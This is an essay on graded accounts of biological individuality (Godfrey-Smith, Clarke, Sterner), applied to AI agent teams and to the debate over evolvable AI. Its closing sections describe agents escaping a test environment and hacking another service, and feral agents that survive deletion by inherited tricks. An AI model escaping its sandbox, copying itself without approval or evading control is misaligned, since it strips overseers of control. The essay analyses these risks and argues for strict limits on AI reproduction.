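Dennett defends grading because evolution leaves no sharp boundaries between kinds. Therapsids, the animals that came between early reptiles and mammals, were just as real as their ancestors and descendants. He also thinks that deciding whether viruses are alive matters less than seeing which Darwinian features they share with bacteria, aspen groves and us. He wants biologists to treat Darwinism itself as a matter of degree, even though definitions with strict conditions are easy to teach.

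This is a good argument against insisting on a sharp line, but it isn't a reason to choose any particular scale. For example, body size also varies smoothly, but it would be a poor guide to what can evolve.

Sterelny values grading for the more practical reason that it can track change over time. If an operator starts passing on all of a team's memories and later lends out its members, the team may pass the yes-or-no test throughout while its grades on nearly every parameter change.

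Queller found that drawing a diagram can be instructive even without measurements. When he and Joan Strassmann plotted living things by how much their parts cooperate and how much they conflict, they realized that no single line separates organisms from everything else. Filling in a profile for an agent team can be similarly useful because it makes people ask who can edit the configuration file.

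Diagrams are also easy to extend. Dennett used Godfrey-Smith's to argue that the gradients from material to purely formal copying and from reproduction to mere persistence deserved more attention. But anyone who dislikes where a case falls can add an axis that moves it. Dennett approves of setting some limits so that the approach doesn't dissolve into "pluralistic mush". One reasonable limit is to accept a new axis only if it helps predict how a population will evolve.

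### Clarke's rival view

In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, Clarke (2013) defends the rival view that bottlenecks and germ lines matter only for their effects. On this view, an individual needs some policing mechanism, which limits selection among its parts, and some demarcation mechanism, which supports selection among wholes.

Policing its parts isn't enough to make something a unit of selection. A human muscle cell has many mechanisms that keep its parts working together, but biologists don't need to count muscle cells to understand human evolution, because the body has suppressed the cells' own ability to take part in selection.

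An immune system can help demarcate colonies, as a skin or a cell wall does for other organisms. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* spread over rocks and often run into one another. Two colonies may fuse their blood vessels, or an immune reaction may destroy the connection and leave a barrier of scar tissue. Biologists think that this rejection protects a colony from cheaters that would take more than their share of its reproduction. Clarke compares the variety of demarcation mechanisms to that of eyes, which differ greatly between insects, molluscs and owls.

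Clarke's view also comes in degrees, and she has a strong argument that it must. Germ lines are complex, so they presumably evolved by selection among whole bodies. But if only things with germ lines could undergo such selection, germ lines could never have evolved. Clarke avoids this circularity by starting with something simpler. Suppose a mutation makes free-living cells slightly sticky, so that they form clumps. Selection can then act weakly on clumps, although the stickiness itself arose without it. It may favour sturdier clumps, which strengthens selection among clumps.

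Clarke and Godfrey-Smith agree that individuality comes in degrees. They disagree about whether to grade the features that usually make selection on wholes effective, or the capacity for selection itself.

### Two ways to examine an agent team

Godfrey-Smith would ask how many files a new team starts from, who can edit those files and how much the members depend on one another. Clarke would ask whether agents can still outcompete their teammates, and whether whole teams can outcompete other teams. On her view, a rule against lending members to other teams could count as a demarcation mechanism.

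Such a rule comes from the operator, not the team. Clarke leaves open whether an individual must contain its own mechanisms, but suggests that outside ones may be enough, especially early in a transition, if they are stable enough for their effect to be heritable. So a permanent rule might count, but one the operator changes every week would not.

In her doctoral thesis, Clarke proposed measuring degrees of individuality with the Price equation, which can divide evolutionary change into a part that comes from selection between groups and a part that comes from selection within them. Take two invented teams of four agents. Some agents claim credit for shared work, so the software copies them more often than their teammates. But teams with many credit-claimers do worse, so the software makes fewer copies from those teams overall:

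| | Credit-claimers | Copies of each | Other agents | Copies of each | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Team B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Four of the eight original agents claim credit, and so do 10 of the 20 copies, because selection between teams and selection within teams cancel out. If the software had copied all members of a team equally often, with the same team totals, only 42.5% of the copies would claim credit. Selection between teams therefore lowers the share by 7.5 percentage points, and selection within teams raises it by the same amount. A rule that made the software copy teammates equally often would be a policing mechanism, even in a team with no bottleneck or germ line.

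This calculation directly measures what matters, but it requires a record of how many copies each agent left. One can work out the bottleneck and germ-soma scores from a team's design before the team has run.

### Sterner's comparison

In *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, Sterner (2015) compares how useful the two views are to biologists, who need a concept of individuality to categorize living things, choose models of selection, generalize across species and explain how new kinds of individual evolve. He concludes that Godfrey-Smith's account is more useful for this work because it uses physical features.

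One reason is that a capacity for selection is hard to observe directly. Another is that a bottleneck has similar effects wherever it occurs, since it erases the results of earlier competition among the parts. Biologists can therefore apply what they learn from one species to others. It is less certain that these findings apply to AI, where a bottleneck may be a text file rather than a cell.

Sterner also finds it hard to tell where Clarke's individuals end. He imagines a clump of identical cells that contains a heritable parasite. If the parasite is part of the clump, there is competition within the clump, which makes it less of an individual. If the parasite is part of the environment, the clump is still uniform. Clarke allows mechanisms to lie outside an individual, so we can't tell from her definition whether the parasite is part of the clump. The same question would arise for an agent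 team that always works with another company's search agent.

But Sterner also finds gaps in Godfrey-Smith's account, which does not explain why only bottlenecks, germ lines and integration should define a paradigm collective. Mules are a problem for both views because they are sterile but clearly individual animals. A biologist who wants to know how much crossbreeding lowers the fitness of horses and donkeys still has to count the mules. Similarly, a team assembled for one job and never copied may work as a unit without having any evolutionary future.

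Sterner describes a case, which he calls purely hypothetical, that closely resembles forking an agent team in software. Each cell in a group divides and sends one daughter to each new group. No cell can outcompete its neighbours, but a useful mutation in one cell can never spread to the rest of the group. A fork likewise gives each new team one copy of every agent. If the agents can't share notes, the team is well policed by Clarke's standard, yet an improvement made by one agent stays with that agent, so the low bottleneck score is a better indicator of the problem than Clarke's standard.

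### Does the score predict what evolves?

If high scores for bottleneck and germ-soma separation determined how groups evolve, groups with the same scores would evolve alike. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020) tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*. In a glass vessel, sticky cells form a mat at the surface, where they can get oxygen. Mutations in the mat produce non-sticky cells, which can disperse and give rise to new mats. The mat resembles a body, and the non-sticky cells a germ line.

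Each generation took nine days. A single sticky cell founded a mat, which grew for six days. The researchers then moved only its non-sticky cells to a fresh vessel, where mutations produced new sticky cells over the next three days. A cell of the most common sticky type founded the next mat. If a mat collapsed or failed to produce the next cell type, it died out, and a surviving group replaced it.

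In one treatment, the researchers kept the non-sticky cells from different mats separate. In the other, they pooled these cells from all the surviving mats and started every vessel from the mixture. Each treatment had 15 populations of eight groups and ran for ten generations.

Rose and colleagues then compared the evolved bacteria with ancestral lines. They measured a mat's fitness by its share of offspring mats in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by the number of cells in a mature mat. The last row comes from another treatment in the same experiment, which the team had reported earlier:

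| How mats reproduced | One-cell founder? | Germ-like phase? | Mat fitness | Cell fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through non-sticky cells, kept separate | Yes | Yes | Rose | Fell |
| Through non-sticky cells, pooled | Yes | Yes | No clear change | Rose |
| Through sticky cells only | Yes | No | Rose | Rose |

The rise in mat fitness in the separate treatment and the rise in cell fitness in the pooled treatment were both statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The change in mat fitness in the pooled treatment was not (p = 0.077).

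The two treatments diverged because of a trade-off. Mats that switched readily between sticky and non-sticky cells left more offspring mats but tended to contain fewer sticky cells. Across the 15 ancestral lines, the correlation between switching rate and the density of sticky cells was −0.71. Switching became much faster when the researchers kept the non-sticky cells separate, but only a little faster when they pooled them. Pooling also led to a higher density of sticky cells.

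Pooling also meant that if one mat produced non-sticky cells early, its descendants could dominate the mixture and then all eight vessels. Rose and colleagues inferred from the mats' identical appearance that pooling had removed much of the variation between groups, though they didn't measure that variation directly. In a computer model with the same trade-off, run 600 times for each treatment, the treatments diverged in much the same way.

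B and G therefore did not predict the result. Mats without a germ-like phase became fitter, while mats that had one but whose cells were pooled did not. Godfrey-Smith's full scheme can accommodate this because his diagram for populations includes variation (V) and competition for reproduction (α), and pooling changed both. But the profiles of AI systems used here omit V and α, so they aren't enough to predict how a population will evolve.

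The experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that bottlenecks and germ lines help selection build complex adaptations, because ten generations of one bacterium are too few to test it. The researchers themselves think a life cycle with a germ-like phase is important, provided something keeps the lineages apart.

Agent teams could have the same problem. Suppose eight teams propose new configuration files, and one team writes 65 of the 100 proposals. An operator who picks the best file from each team gives all eight a successor. An operator who pools the proposals and draws eight at random will take about five from the prolific team, regardless of their quality. If each new team starts from one file that only its lead can edit, B and G are high in both cases, but the second operator's method favors teams that write more proposals.

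### Collectives without the usual features

Biofilms challenge the scheme from the other direction, because they are well organized but have no bottleneck. They often contain several species, held together on a surface by a matrix of carbohydrates. Sterner suggests that biologists may need more than one model of a good individual.

Godfrey-Smith could reply that biofilms can be organized and still score low. A low score implies that selection among whole biofilms probably did little to organize them. Selection on each kind of microbe, with the others as part of its environment, could have organized them instead, as with the ants and acacias. Researchers could test this by starting new biofilms from samples of old ones and checking whether the differences between the old ones reappear. If they do, biofilms inherit more as wholes than their low score suggests.

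In *Reproduction Expanded* (2016), Maureen O'Malley questions the concept of reproduction itself, which she thinks biologists have based too heavily on animals. Some single-celled organisms spread their reproductive strategies over several generations, and some partnerships combine different ways of reproducing from several lineages.

Godfrey-Smith's broad definition can handle many life cycles that span several generations. Ferns, for example, look like their grandparents, so one can measure fidelity over two generations instead of one. Partnerships are harder, because the partners may reproduce at different times and there may be no moment when the whole has reproduced. One can follow each lineage separately, but then the partnership gets no fidelity score of its own. An AI product could raise the same difficulty if its model, instructions and tools had separate lines of descent. Researchers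 would then have to score each part before asking whether the product as a whole has any offspring.

### Counting offspring

Biologists using a graded scale still have to decide what to count. Female aphids reproduce without sex all summer, then sexually once at the end of the season. Janzen regarded all the insects in a summer's clone as parts of one individual. Someone who looks for bottlenecks would count each insect as a separate individual, because each one grows from a single unfertilized cell.

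Clarke explains why the choice matters. Suppose all the insects in a clone start the summer with one version of a gene, but a mutant version spreads until 80% of them carry it. Only 20% of the insects that could become parents of next year's clones still have the old version. A scientist who counts only whole clones will overlook this and expect most of next year's clones to carry the old version.

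We have to decide what counts as an offspring before we can calculate fidelity or intrinsic dependence. Suppose an operator forks team A 50 times for an afternoon's work and then deletes the copies, while five other companies each make one copy of team B and keep it for later use. If every running copy counts, A has ten times as many offspring as B. If only copies that could have descendants count, A has none and B has five.

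Grading can still help people decide which levels to count at. Clarke recommends measuring traits at every level where the capacity for selection is more than negligible, but leaves the exact cut-off to practical judgement. She notes that omitting a level with a weak capacity causes a smaller error than omitting one with a strong capacity. Biologists can usually ignore selection among the cells of a mammal, for example. For AI systems, researchers could calculate the results using both ways of counting and investigate further only if the conclusions differ.

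### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions and that natural selection will therefore tend to make them selfish and eager to dominate. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich used Godfrey-Smith's scheme to reply that meeting the conditions doesn't settle how close AI is to a paradigm case. Grading clearly helps here, because knowing that AI undergoes natural selection isn't enough to predict what it will become.

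Boudry and Friederich take several dimensions from Godfrey-Smith and discuss two others. One is how far traits pass between lineages instead of only from parents to offspring. The other is how far intelligent agents direct evolution. They consider the second the most important difference between AI's evolution and paradigm cases.

But directedness covers two things with different effects. One is directed variation, where engineers can design a large improvement instead of waiting for many small random ones. This takes AI further from the Darwinian paradigm, because design explains more of the improvement and selection explains less.

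People can also direct selection by choosing which systems to copy, without necessarily lowering any of the five scores. A dairy cow starts from one cell, has a germ line and passes on its traits just as its wild ancestors did. S can also remain high if farmers choose cows for milk yield. The cow is therefore as close to the paradigm corner as a wild ox. Breeding changes which traits succeed, and neither of Godfrey-Smith's diagrams has an axis for that. The position of AI in Darwinian space therefore doesn't establish that people will select for obedient AI, though Boudry and Friederich may well be right that they will.

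The debate continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry replied in the same journal, after making the argument at greater length in a blog post.

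Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses two examples from Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved among them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

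Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about models that anyone can download and modify. They argue that when many users and competitors influence which versions spread, the process resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry still considers this breeding, because medieval crops also came from many separate decisions by farmers.

It would help to add another axis for the share of copying that people decide on. Suppose that in one month people test agents and make 9,500 copies of them, while agents start another 500 copies on their own. People then control 95% of the copying, which supports Boudry. But if the agents' copies double every month while people continue to make 9,500, five months later the agents will be making 16,000 copies a month, or about 63% of the total. That would support the warning that an ecosystem is approaching. Tracking people's share over time would tell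 us more than deciding which of the two words fits today.

Such an axis would also distinguish loss of control from evolution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. A reader of Boudry's later post, *What Does AI Want?*, cited this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The agents had escaped human control over their actions, but feral evolution would also require them to produce further agents that inherited their differences and spread because of those differences.

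Grading doesn't help on other points. Müller and colleagues object that people bred farm animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than people without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves in a game, while an agent may be able to run commands on other computers. No score for how AI systems reproduce would settle this disagreement, because it is about the effects of intelligence.

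### Writing a rule

Both sides favour strict limits on AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under centralized human control, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

One reason to be so strict is that incomplete control can select for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this point. Suppose defenders delete 99% of a million feral agents, and the remaining 10,000 survive because of an inherited trick. After about seven doublings, there are a million again, all with the trick. Control comes in degrees, but a small gap in it can undo most of the benefit, so a sharp cut-off makes sense in this case.

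The five scores would be a poor basis for drawing that line. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal Darwinian cases, because they copy themselves without any source of variation. These viruses can still do a great deal of damage, but a rule limited to near-paradigm cases would miss them. A better criterion is whether a program can start copies of itself without a person's approval. The rule would also have to specify whether one approval covers a single copy, ten thousand copies, or copies that can go on to make more.

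Regulators could use the graded scale to decide what to inspect first. Among programs that can copy themselves, the most urgent are those whose copies vary and pass on their differences, because attempts to remove them could make the next generation harder to remove.
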